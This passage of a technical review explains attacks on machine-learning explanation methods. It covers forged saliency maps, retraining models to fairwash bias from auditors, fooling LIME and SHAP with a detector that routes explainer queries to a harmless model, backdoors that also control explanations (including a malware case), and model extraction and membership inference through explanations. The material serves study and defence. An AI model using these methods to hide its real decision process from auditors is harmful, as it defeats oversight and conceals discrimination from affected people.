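The first term pulls the map towards the target $m_t$, as in ADV². The second penalises any change in the outputs, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The attacker thus tries to preserve both the label and the confidence in every class.

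They tested six explainers on the network VGG-16, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each. The target for each photograph was the map of another photograph chosen at random. In one case, an almost unchanged picture of a dog produced the map of a cat. Every photograph kept its label, the median change in the outputs was around 0.001, and the maps closely resembled their targets. A radiologist who checked the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence would therefore find nothing wrong with either. The attack gave comparable results on three other networks. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends this research to models that process images and text together.

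### Curvature and the maximum change in the map

Dombrowski and colleagues explain these results geometrically. The inputs that give the same output as the original input form a surface, and an attacker can move along it without changing the prediction. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so its direction stays the same where the surface is flat but can change greatly over a short distance where the surface bends sharply.

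For example, let $f(a, b) = a^2 + b^2$. The inputs with output 0.01 form a circle of radius 0.1. The gradient points along $a$ at $(0.1, 0)$ and along $b$ at $(0, 0.1)$, so an attacker who moves each feature by 0.1 can shift all the importance from $a$ to $b$ without changing the output. On a circle of radius 10, the attacker would have to move each feature by 10 to do the same. Curvature measures how sharply a curve bends, and for a circle it is 1 divided by the radius.

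The theorem applies to networks whose units use softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, a smooth approximation of the ReLU that becomes more accurate as $\beta$ grows. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient rescaled to length 1, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels the same. For two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with equal output,

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0).$$

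Here $d(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path between $p$ and $p_0$ along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The path must stay within the neighbourhood, and the gradient's length must be at least some $c > 0$ throughout.

To prove this, let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. When the input moves along the surface, the rescaled gradient turns at a rate of at most $\lVert H \rVert / c$. Dombrowski and colleagues show that $\lVert H \rVert$ is at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights. This limits the curvature everywhere on the path, and adding up the turns gives the result. On the circle of radius 0.1, a quarter turn has length 0.157 and the curvature is 10, so the bound is $0.157 \times 10 = 1.57$. The rescaled gradient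 actually changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a distance of 1.41.

The theorem gives an upper limit, so low curvature rules out large changes to the explanation, but high curvature doesn't prove that an attacker can find one. It gives no guarantee for ReLU networks, because the bound grows without limit as $\beta$ increases. A ReLU network's surface consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, which the attacker can exploit, as in the $\max(a, b)$ example. The bound also explains why smoothing the explanation can serve as a defence. The bound covers only the gradient map, although the attack worked on explainers that calculate importance differently.

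For deep networks, the guaranteed limit may be too large to be useful. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives a bound on the Hessian from the norm of each layer's weight matrix and limits on the activation function's first and second derivatives. If every norm is 2 and both limits are 1, the bound is 112 for three layers and about 2.1 million for ten. The true Hessian may be much smaller. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest a similar bound and warn that such bounds are rarely tight.

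### A one-step attack without access to the model

The attacks so far need the network's gradients, but *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents a prediction-preserving attack that uses only the system's predictions and explanations. The attacker submits a photograph, for example of a dog, and notes the second most likely class, such as "cat". The attacker then picks the cat picture that the classifier labels most confidently from a collection and asks for its explanation. Finally, the attacker blends the most important pixel values from the cat picture faintly into the same positions in the dog picture. With a blending weight of 0.03, each affected value is 97% dog and 3% cat.

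The table shows how much the map changed for DeepLIFT SHAP, an explainer that compares the network's activations with those for several reference inputs. The blending weight is 0.03, and each cell gives the result for the attack first, then for random noise. A change of 0% means the maps are identical, while two maps with equal totals and no overlap would differ by 200%.

| Share of important values blended in | ResNet-18 (attack / noise) | Vision transformer (attack / noise) |
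|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% / 15.1% | 25.9% / 11.0% |
| 5% | 27.2% / 29.1% | 54.2% / 23.2% |
| 10% | 37.6% / 35.4% | 71.9% / 31.5% |
| 20% | 49.0% / 41.9% | 88.6% / 41.1% |

On the vision transformer, the attack changed the maps more than twice as much as noise did, while the classifier's confidence changed by at most about 1.4 percentage points. On ResNet-18, noise changed the maps slightly more than the attack did at the two smallest settings, and the attack changed them only modestly more at the other two. The attack also altered the images and the confidence somewhat more than noise did. The ResNet results are therefore better evidence that its maps are unstable than that the attack's design is effective.

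The attacker can't choose the resulting map, so this method wouldn't reliably direct a biopsy needle to a particular place, but it could still make the explanation misleading. To use it against a clinic's system, an attacker would need only a suitable collection of images and the ability to upload pictures and see the system's overlays.

### Is the explainer unfaithful, or is the classifier irregular?

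When a map changes sharply but the prediction stays the same, the explainer may be describing the classifier inaccurately, or the classifier may behave so irregularly that even an accurate map has to change sharply. In the first case, a hospital could replace the explainer and keep the classifier. In the second, a more faithful explainer would only show the irregularity more clearly.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) supports the view that the explainer is at fault with a theorem. If the map varies much more than the classifier's output within a small neighbourhood, the explanation's largest error there is at least the difference between the two amounts of variation, so the map must misdescribe the classifier somewhere in that neighbourhood. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also connects stability with faithfulness. It argues that without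 robustness, several conflicting explanations of the same behaviour can exist, and that robust explanations should help to find the faithful ones.

Ghorbani and colleagues think the saliency maps before and after an attack differ because the network itself is fragile. Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in one particular input. The attack changes the input, and the new map correctly shows the sensitivity at the new input.

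The $\max(a, b)$ example shows that these positions rest on different definitions of faithfulness. At $(0.51, 0.50)$, the gradient map is $(1, 0)$. It is more faithful at the point itself, and correctly predicts that raising $b$ by 0.005 has no effect. The compromise map $(0.5, 0.5)$ is more faithful in the wider neighbourhood. It predicts a rise of 0.025 for a 0.05 increase in either feature, while the true rises are 0.05 for $a$ and 0.04 for $b$. Its larger error is therefore 0.025, compared with 0.04 for the gradient map, which predicts no change when $b$ increases. The compromise map is also stable, since it describes $(0.50, 0.51)$ equally well.

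Stability is not enough, because a map that never changes is perfectly stable but useless. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes this as a trade-off between faithfulness and sensitivity, though an avoidable one. A gradient map is completely faithful only where the function has no curvature, so a smoother classifier can have maps that are both more stable and more faithful.

Experiments that change one component at a time show that both the classifier and the explanation method contribute to unstable maps. Boopathy and colleagues kept the explainer, CAM, and compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained on adversarial images to protect their labels. They then attacked the maps without changing the predictions and measured the rank correlation between the original and attacked maps, where 1 means the entries kept the same order and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. On handwritten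 digits with a large attack budget, the correlation was −0.085 for the ordinary classifier and 0.857 for the adversarially trained one. On a subset of ImageNet with a budget of 8 brightness steps, it was 0.673 and 0.884. The training didn't target the maps, so much of their instability must have come from the ordinary classifiers. Dombrowski and colleagues instead kept the classifier and recovered the original maps by smoothing the explanation.

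Some misleading maps can't be blamed on an irregular classifier, such as a Grad-CAM map that omits the pasted patch responsible for the wrong label. With RTS, an attacker who fools the separate masking network can produce a false map however smooth the classifier is. The case for blaming the classifier is strongest for gradient maps, which are exact by definition at the input they explain. But even an exact map can mislead a radiologist who is choosing where to take a biopsy, because it shows which pixels of the altered scan the classifier is most sensitive to. An attacker can change which pixels those are without changing where the tumour is.

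## What if the attacker controls the model instead of the input?

An attacker who controls the model can forge explanations for many inputs without altering each one. Noppel reports that preparing ten images to fool Grad-CAM took about 90 seconds on an ordinary graphics card, whereas an attacker who manipulates the model does most of the work before anyone uses it. A hospital that installs a manipulated model may then get misleading explanations for unaltered photographs.

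The manipulated model still has to pass the buyer's tests, usually by being about as accurate as an honest one.

### Retraining a model to produce misleading maps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further to minimise

$$\ell_{\mathrm{class}}(w) + \lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{fool}}(w),$$

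where $w$ stands for the network's parameters. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the network accurate. The second measures how far its maps are from what the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. ADV² uses a similar loss, but there the attacker adjusts the pixels of one image, while here the attacker adjusts the parameters that process every image.

In the simplest version, the attacker wants every map to highlight the same uninformative region, such as the border of the picture. The second term is the average squared difference between the network's maps and a fixed mask of that region. Another version penalises any importance the maps give to the pixels that the original network ranked highest, and a third pushes the map's centre of mass away from its original position.

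Heo and colleagues also swapped the explanations for two classes, elephants and fire engines. They made collages containing both and trained the network until its explanation map for "elephant" matched the original map for "fire engine", and vice versa. A reviewer checking why the network predicted "elephant" would then see the fire engine highlighted.

They tested these manipulations on Grad-CAM and on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed. The manipulated networks lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, or about 1 point when the right class only had to be among the top five predictions. The maps were misleading across the whole validation set, including images the attacker had not used in training. In the border version, LRP gave low or negative scores to objects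 in the middle of the picture.

Heo and colleagues found that a network manipulated to fool one explainer often fooled the others too. One of the explainers they fooled, Grad-CAM, had passed an earlier test of whether maps change when researchers randomise a network's parameters. Passing that test shows that an explainer's maps depend on the network, but the maps can still mislead.

Heo and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a regulator to approve its income predictor. The regulator can measure accuracy on held-out data, but has to rely on explanations to find out whether the model uses race. They trained such a model on census data, and LRP gave high importance to race and sex. They then retrained it to push those two scores towards zero, with essentially no change in accuracy.

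However, similar accuracy doesn't prove that the retrained model still relies on race. Training that penalises the importance of race might partly remove that reliance, in which case the new map would be at least partly right. Noppel points out that other researchers use similar training to improve models, for example by rewarding an image classifier when its maps highlight the object rather than the background. He warns that this training may also falsify the explanation without changing how the model decides. A stronger demonstration would change only the explanation and leave the model's decisions unchanged.

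### Why identical predictions allow different gradients

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, provide this demonstration, starting with a bank that discriminates against women. Its model scores applicants by

$$0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income},$$

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is on a similar scale. If two applicants both have an income of 1, the man scores 1.0 and the woman −0.8. The model converts these scores into probabilities of 73% and 31%, so he gets the loan and she doesn't. The coefficients make the discrimination obvious.

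The bank now adds a third feature, the tax each applicant has paid. If everyone pays 40% of their income, then $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every real applicant. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing anyone's result, but the coefficients become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. For the woman, the gradient-times-input map changes from $(-0.9, 0.1)$ to $(-0.9, 400.1, -400)$. Gender looks negligible next to the two financial features, although it still decides whether she gets the loan.

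The new map is also the integrated-gradients map with a baseline of zero. Its entries still add up to −0.8, so a completeness check would not detect the change.

The trick works because real applicants occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs. Nobody in the data has an income of 1 and taxes of 0.5, so the bank can choose how the model treats such inputs. Anders and colleagues prove that an attacker has the same freedom with much more complicated models. They assume that real data lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. For example, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, but most combinations of those numbers look like static. Relatively few directions lead from a real photograph to other realistic ones.

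Let $D$ be the number of input features and $d$ the number of dimensions of the surface. The theorem states that for any classifier $f$ with bounded gradients and any target map, there is another classifier $\tilde f$ that has the same output as $f$ everywhere on the surface and a gradient map whose mean squared error from the target is at most $d/D$.

The proof divides the gradient into two parts. The part along the surface describes how the output changes from one realistic input to another, so two classifiers that agree on the whole surface must share it. The part perpendicular to the surface describes how the output changes as the input stops being realistic. Agreement on real data doesn't constrain this part, and Anders and colleagues show that an attacker can always extend the function off the surface with any perpendicular gradient they choose.

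The attacker therefore sets $D - d$ components of the gradient equal to the target and must leave the other $d$ unchanged. After rescaling, all components lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each of the $d$ unchanged components contributes a squared error of at most 1. The average squared error over all $D$ components is therefore at most $d/D$. For example, if photographs vary in 1,500 independent directions, this bound is about 0.01.

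No amount of testing on realistic data can therefore show that a gradient map is trustworthy. Two classifiers can give the same output for every realistic photograph and have almost completely different maps. The theorem also casts doubt on gradient maps when there is no attacker, because ordinary training doesn't determine the perpendicular part either. Anders and colleagues regard this part as essentially random noise left over from training. Their proposed remedy, discussed in a later section, removes it from the map.

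The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but not that a network of a given design can represent it or that an attacker can find it. Anders and colleagues therefore trained manipulated networks on three collections of small images. The loss penalised differences between the outputs of the manipulated and original networks, and between the explanation maps and a target image of the number 42. The resulting maps had a structural similarity to the target of around 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, much less than in the experiments by Heo and colleagues, and the class probabilities stayed almost the same.

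One manipulated network produced explanation maps showing the number 42 with gradient saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The theorem covers the first two methods and a simple form of LRP. It doesn't cover CAM or Grad-CAM, which use the network's inner layers, so it can't fully explain why Heo and colleagues could forge Grad-CAM maps.

### Attacks on LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, but they also depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for altered copies of an input. For tabular data, it makes these copies by adding random noise to every feature of a person's record. SHAP, which uses rules from game theory to divide credit among features, replaces some features with typical values from elsewhere in the data. Either method may produce an impossible record, such as a 19-year-old with thirty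 years of criminal history.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how someone can exploit this. They reduced real records and LIME's altered copies to two dimensions and plotted them, and the two groups already looked clearly different. A program can therefore learn to tell a real person from a query made by an explainer. The attacker combines such a detector with two models:

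$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record,} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The biased model $f$ makes the decisions about real people, while the harmless model $\psi$ answers most of the explainer's queries. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly describe $\psi$, which affects real people only when the detector makes a mistake.

Slack and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica journalists had collected to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Their biased model used only race, labelling every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The harmless model used one or two made-up features unrelated to race. In a second test, on 1,000 German loan applicants, the biased model used only gender, and the harmless model used the size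 of the loan payments relative to income. A third test used crime data from 1,994 American communities.

According to Slack and colleagues, LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any of the people or communities in the tests. In the loan case, a rejected woman might read that her payments were too high for her income, a believable reason that played no part in the decision.

The detector doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it recognises 95 of every 100 altered copies and misses the other 5 at random. Race then determines 5 of the answers and the harmless feature determines 95, so LIME gives the harmless feature about 19 times as much weight as race. In practice, the misses are unlikely to be random, because copies that closely resemble a real record are the hardest to recognise. LIME also counts those copies most heavily, so race might matter more in the explanation than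 this calculation suggests.

Makrut, the attack on LIME mentioned earlier, changes the model's probabilities without changing its decisions, so it needs no detector. Noppel reports that it also works against SHAP and, with small adaptations, against RISE, a third black-box explainer. Researchers are still looking for countermeasures to the attack by Slack and colleagues, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

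### Fairwashing

Fairwashing, or making an unfair model look fair through its explanations, doesn't require the substitute models described earlier. The bank with the tax feature and the rigged COMPAS model are also examples of fairwashing. According to *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022), Dimanov and colleagues used another method. They modified models so that sensitive features such as sex and race received low importance while the predictions stayed nearly the same.

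A company that fairwashes its model runs the system itself, so it doesn't need to disguise an altered input. The model makes the harmful decisions in its normal operation.

Fairwashing may also fail to hide crude bias. Anyone who counted the rigged COMPAS model's decisions by race would see that it labelled all African-American defendants high-risk and no one else. Explanations matter more when the groups differ in ways that might justify different decisions. If women in the data had lower incomes than men, for instance, a bank could say that its model rejects more women because of their incomes, and a fairwashed explanation would appear to confirm this.

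### Backdoors that also control the explanation

An ordinary backdoor changes only the prediction, and explainers often reveal it by highlighting the trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a photograph. Noppel and colleagues built backdoors that also control the explanation.

The attacker takes an honestly trained network and trains it further on both clean images and images with the trigger. The loss again combines classification with a penalty for explanation maps that differ from their targets. For clean images, the target is the original network's map, so that the owner notices nothing unusual. For images with the trigger, the label and target map depend on the attack. A prediction-preserving attack keeps the correct label but uses a map of the attacker's choice. A dual attack uses a chosen map and a wrong label. An explanation-preserving attack uses a wrong label but keeps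 the original network's map for the same image without the trigger.

The experiments used small photographs from CIFAR-10 and a ResNet that was 91.9% accurate before the manipulation. The trigger covered 1.6% of the image. The researchers attacked gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which weights the network's inner grids by LRP scores. The table gives the figures from Noppel's dissertation. The first number in each cell is the accuracy on clean images. The second is the share of images with the trigger that received the label the attacker wanted, which is the correct label in the prediction-preserving attack.

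| Explainer | Prediction-preserving | Dual | Explanation-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 91.7% / 81.6% | 91.7% / 100% | 91.6% / 100% |
| Grad-CAM | 91.6% / 89.3% | 91.7% / 100% | 91.3% / 99.9% |
| Relevance-CAM | 91.3% / 88.8% | 91.7% / 100% | 90.9% / 99.8% |

In the dual attack, the target map was a square, and all three explainers closely reproduced it. A square would surprise any reviewer, but the same method works with less conspicuous targets. Noppel and colleagues also used a blurry random pattern, which might persuade an analyst that the explainer had malfunctioned and the image wasn't worth pursuing. Grad-CAM's maps matched this pattern almost exactly. Gradient saliency was harder to control. Its maps consist of scattered dots, and the attack could not reliably invert them so that areas of low importance became areas of high importance.

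One model can contain several backdoors. A model with four triggers, each producing an explanation map of a different shape, still had an accuracy above 91% on clean images.

Noppel and colleagues found that a network manipulated to fool gradient saliency did not fool the two CAM methods, though attacks on one CAM method partly carried over to the other. Heo and colleagues had found that manipulations transferred more widely. The results may differ because Heo's team computed gradient saliency and some of their LRP maps at a late layer of the network, close to the layer Grad-CAM uses, whereas Noppel's team computed gradient saliency for the pixels. Noppel's team also reports fooling all three explainers at once by including them all in the loss.

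Defences that rely on explanations to find a trigger failed against the explanation-preserving backdoors.

### The Android malware case

The same method works on data other than images. Drebin detects malicious Android apps from features such as the permissions they request and the functions they call. An analyst who wants to know why it flagged an app might look at the ten most important features. Noppel trained a Drebin classifier on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. Roughly a tenth of the about 130,000 apps were malicious.

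The attacker needs a dual attack here, which changes the label and makes the explanation list harmless features. An explanation-preserving attack would make little sense because the system would label the app harmless and then list the features that make it look malicious. The trigger consisted of entries that don't affect how the app runs, and the target explanation was the ten features most common in harmless apps.

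In one example, the explanation for a malicious app without the trigger listed the ability to display windows over other apps, create shortcuts and look up the phone's location in the mobile network. With the trigger added, the explanation listed internet access, information about the network connection and the standard entries for starting an app from the home screen, none of which would alarm an analyst.

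Over ten repetitions, every malicious app with the trigger passed as harmless, and on average 99.9% of the top ten features were the ones the attacker had chosen. For apps without the trigger, the manipulated and original models shared about 88% of their top ten features.

The manipulation left some traces in the test results. Precision, the share of flagged apps that really were malicious, fell from 66% to 57%, while recall, the share of malicious apps that the model caught, rose from 70% to 81%. The F1 score, which combines the two, barely changed, from 0.679 to 0.672, so a buyer who looked only at that score could miss the difference. A buyer who had the figures for both models would see that the manipulated one raised more false alarms, but this alone would hardly suggest a backdoor.

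### Composite attacks

This kind of backdoor has two drawbacks for the attacker. It requires control over the training process, and the attacker has to decide in advance what the false explanations will look like, even though a map that suits one photograph may look absurd on another.

In his dissertation, Noppel proposes composite attacks, which manipulate both the model and the input. The attacker first adds an ordinary backdoor by contributing images with the trigger and the wrong label to the training data. The attacker doesn't need to control the training itself. Later, when submitting a photograph with the trigger, the attacker also makes small changes to the other pixels to produce a suitable explanation map for that photograph. Because the backdoor already causes the wrong label, these changes can mostly target the explanation.

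Noppel compared this method with competing methods on CIFAR-10, adding poisoned images equal to 1% of the training data. The table shows the results for attacks meant to preserve the clean image's map. Each cell gives the share of images that received the target label, then the average squared distance from the clean map.

| Attack | Gradient saliency | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 99.6% / 0.028 | 99.6% / 0.124 |
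| ADV² | 48.5% / 0.015 | 31.0% / 0.005 |
| Explanation-aware backdoor | 99.9% / 0.023 | 100% / 0.015 |
| Composite attack | 100% / 0.006 | 100% / 0.001 |

The composite attack did best on both measures. ADV² changed the label far less often than in the original experiments, where it almost always succeeded. The small images may be part of the reason, since the attacker can adjust only about 3,000 numbers instead of 150,528. Noppel also chose the settings by a search that rewarded both a changed label and an accurate map, which may have led to more accurate maps but fewer wrong labels.

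With Grad-CAM, the explanation-aware backdoor matched a fixed target, such as a square or a patch in the corner opposite the trigger, more closely than the composite attack did. At a medium cut-off, Noppel found that Grad-CAM highlighted 95% of the trigger's pixels when the attacker did nothing to hide them, 5% under a composite attack that moved the importance to the opposite corner, and none under the explanation-aware backdoor. The composite attacker can't change the trigger's own pixels, and in a separate experiment, maps were harder to forge in areas where the attacker couldn't change the image.

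The attacker also needs detailed knowledge of the finished model. Noppel prepared images using one poisoned network and tested them on others trained the same way. The trigger still produced the wrong label at least 99.8% of the time, but the forged maps no longer resembled their targets. Someone who can poison the data but never sees the finished model can therefore cause wrong labels, but can't reliably hide the trigger from Grad-CAM.

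### Who could mount these attacks?

The supplier of a model is in the best position to attack it, because the supplier controls the training and the customer sees only the trained model. For a backdoor, someone must also get the trigger into the inputs later. This can be easy if the trigger is a physical object, such as a sticker placed next to a mole before taking the photograph.

An insider or intruder who replaces the hospital's current model must use a replacement that behaves much like it, but may also have access to the software that prepares images for the classifier. The attacker could use that software to insert the trigger without touching the patient or the camera.

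Attackers who can only contribute training data have fewer options. Noppel describes a master's thesis that tried to create an explanation-aware backdoor through poisoned data alone. It worked in some settings, but the attacker had to alter every batch of training images separately, which took great effort, and the attack failed if the graphics card or the order of the batches changed. Poisoning is more practical against LIME. Noppel reports that Makrut works through poisoning if the attacker adds examples that resemble LIME's altered copies, with labels the attacker chooses.

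An audited company has the most control, because it trains and runs the model and may also produce the explanations that the auditor reads. It has a motive to manipulate them, since an accurate explanation might keep the model from being approved.

### What would an auditor need?

Accuracy tests can't reveal these manipulations, since the attacks are all designed to keep accuracy about the same. Heo and colleagues argue that a regulator can't detect a forged explanation without the original model or the training data, which companies rarely disclose. An auditor with the data could train her own model and compare its maps with the company's. She would also need to know how much the maps of two honestly trained models normally differ, or she might mistake ordinary variation for fraud.

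If the company supplies the explanations, an auditor can't rule out that they come from a substitute model, so she has to run the explainer herself on the model that makes the real decisions.

She may detect discrimination better without an explainer. In the bank example, she could take a real female applicant's record, change only the gender and submit it again. Income and taxes would still match, so the altered record would be realistic. The woman's score would rise from −0.8 to 1.0, however the model behaved on unrealistic inputs. The test is harder when other features depend on gender or race, because changing one feature alone may then produce an unrealistic record.

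She could also submit unrealistic records on purpose. A record for a woman with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.5 would score −100.8 in the manipulated bank model, a sign that something is badly wrong. But such a record would hide the problem in the rigged COMPAS model, because the detector would pass it to the harmless model.

But the rigged COMPAS model has a different weakness. LIME's linear model is supposed to approximate the decision it explains, and a linear model that depends on a harmless feature unrelated to race can't reproduce decisions that depend only on race. An auditor who compared LIME's predictions with the actual decisions for a few hundred real defendants would find that they often disagreed. An attacker could make the disagreement less obvious by choosing a harmless-looking feature that correlates with race, such as postcode.

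Backdoors are harder to find because the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present, and the auditor doesn't know the trigger. Noppel recommends collecting suspicious inputs while the model is in use and regularly testing the model on them, since a backdoor may become detectable only after someone uses it.

Many detectors exist for ordinary backdoors. Some look for unusual patterns in a network's parameters or in the activity of its units. Noppel expects similar techniques to work against models with manipulated explanations, but he knows of no in-depth study of this. The attacks that preserve predictions may be the hardest to detect, because there are no wrong labels to look for.

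## Can explanations reveal private data or help copy the model?

An accurate explanation can also help an attacker, because it contains more information about the model than a label does. In the fairwashing example, the bank's original formula is $0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income}$. If the bank keeps this formula secret but releases one gradient map, $(0.9, 0.1)$, the recipient has both weights and therefore the whole model.

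The same is true of any linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$, whose gradient is the weight vector $w$. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out that converting the score into a probability $p$ doesn't hide the weights. With the usual sigmoid function, the gradient of the probability is $p(1 - p)\,w$, and the attacker knows $p$. If $p$ is 0.8 and the map is $(0.144, 0.016)$, dividing by $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ recovers the weights 0.9 and 0.1. For such a model with 784 input pixels, one query that returns a gradient replaces 784 queries that return only the output. A map of absolute values, as in gradient saliency, still reveals the size of each weight but not its sign.

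Attackers can estimate gradients without an explainer if the system returns precise probabilities. They change one input value at a time and record how the output changes. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes 150,529 queries, one for the original image and one for each of its 150,528 colour values. If an explainer returns the raw gradient, they need only one query.

### Copying a neural network

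Milli and colleagues extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, using the jumps in the gradient at the borders between linear regions. For example, the gradient of $f(a, b) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ is $(3, 0)$ where only $a$ is positive and $(3, 2)$ where both are. The difference, $(0, 2)$, gives the weights of the unit that switched on at the border.

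The attacker finds such borders by binary search along a random line, then solves a set of linear equations to determine the signs. Milli and colleagues prove that if the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, a number of queries proportional to $h \log h$ very probably recovers a network with $h$ hidden units. This number doesn't depend on the number of input features $d$, whereas an attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries.

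For deeper networks, the researchers trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, the same kind of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Gradients help partly because they make each answer longer, since a gradient for a digit image has at least 784 entries. A limit on the number of queries therefore restricts an attacker much less when every answer includes a gradient.

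Later researchers copied models without any real data and with other kinds of explanation. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one of these studies, Miura and colleagues used gradient maps to train a CIFAR-10 copy to 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, where an earlier method needed 20 million, though most services would notice either number of queries. Counterfactual explanations, which show an applicant the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, can take far fewer queries to exploit because they lie close to the decision boundary. Aïvodji and colleagues needed 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with an income classifier about 93% of the time.

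Oksuz and colleagues conclude that the term "black box" understates what an attacker gets from such a system. The parameters stay hidden, but the explainer acts as a gradient oracle, returning a gradient for any query. An attacker can also use a good copy of the model as the substitute in the black-box attacks described earlier.

### Was this person's record in the training data?

In membership inference, the attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If a hospital trained a model only on melanoma patients, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

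Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether an explanation can reveal that a record was in the training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so predictions for them are more confident and change less when a feature changes. In the sigmoid model above, the gradient is proportional to $f(x)(1 - f(x))$. This factor is 0.21 at a probability of 0.7 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so the map's entries are about 21 times smaller for the more confident prediction. The attacker calculates the variance of the entries and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains shadow models on similar data, where the members are known.

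With gradient maps, the attack beat random guessing on shopping histories with 600 features and Texas hospital stays with 6,170. It failed on census records and data about diabetic patients. The models for these two datasets were about as accurate on new records as on training records, which suggests they had memorised little. The attack also failed on photographs, even though one image classifier scored 97% on its training images and only 29% on new ones. The variance differed so much across photographs that no single threshold worked.

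Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, avoided this problem by judging each photograph separately. The attacker trains some shadow models with the photograph and some without it, and records the variance or total size of the photograph's explanation map in each. The attacker then checks which group the real model's value fits better. To train shadow models on the photograph, the attacker must know or guess its label, although Huang and colleagues describe the attack as needing no true labels.

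The table shows results for vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with gradient-times-input maps. Each cell gives the share of training photographs that the attacker identified while mistaking 0.1% or 1% of non-training photographs for training ones.

| Attack | 0.1% wrongly accused | 1% wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| One variance threshold for all images | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| Variance, judged per image | 2.5% | 12.0% |
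| Total size, judged per image | 9.3% | 15.6% |
| Probability of the true class, judged per image | 5.4% | 9.5% |

The single threshold hardly beats random guessing, which would give 0.1% and 1%. An attacker who used the total size of the map to test 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members would correctly identify about 93 members and mistake one non-member for a member. If only 10 of 10,000 candidates were members, the same attack would flag about one member and ten non-members.

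The last row also changes an earlier conclusion. Shokri and colleagues had found that explanations added nothing once the attacker knew the model's loss, which depends on the probability of the true class. In the later tests, attacks using the map alone did better than attacks using that probability. But the explanation isn't necessarily responsible when an attack is stronger. Oksuz and colleagues discuss a 2024 attack by Liu, Wu and colleagues that alters the regions an explainer marks as important and measures the classifier's confidence. A version of this attack without any explanation also did much better than older attacks.

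Explanations made of training examples, such as those from influence functions, leak private data most directly, because querying the model with a training record often returns that record as the explanation. Shokri and colleagues recovered almost the entire training set with carefully chosen queries when the data had many features. Minorities' data were at greater risk because unusual records have more influence on the model.

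### Reconstructing the input from its explanation

An explanation can also expose the person it was made for, even if the model never trained on that person's data. In an earlier example, the score $2a - b$ at the input $(0.4, 1.0)$ had the gradient-times-input map $(0.8, -1.0)$. Anyone who knows the weights, $2$ and $-1$, can divide the map by them to recover the input.

An attacker can train a second network to invert a neural network. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, imagine a system that recognises emotions from faces, for example to monitor drowsy drivers. The attacker obtains the system's prediction and explanation map for someone's photograph from a data breach, but not the photograph itself. The attacker then queries the system with other photographs and trains a network to turn the resulting predictions and maps back into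 faces.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether a face-recognition network could identify the people in the reconstructions. With explanation maps, it did so up to 33 times as often as with predictions alone. The gain was this large partly because the predictions were six emotion probabilities, which contain little information about who someone is. When the original system identified celebrities instead, its predictions already contained that information, and explanations improved the result by a factor of 2.4.

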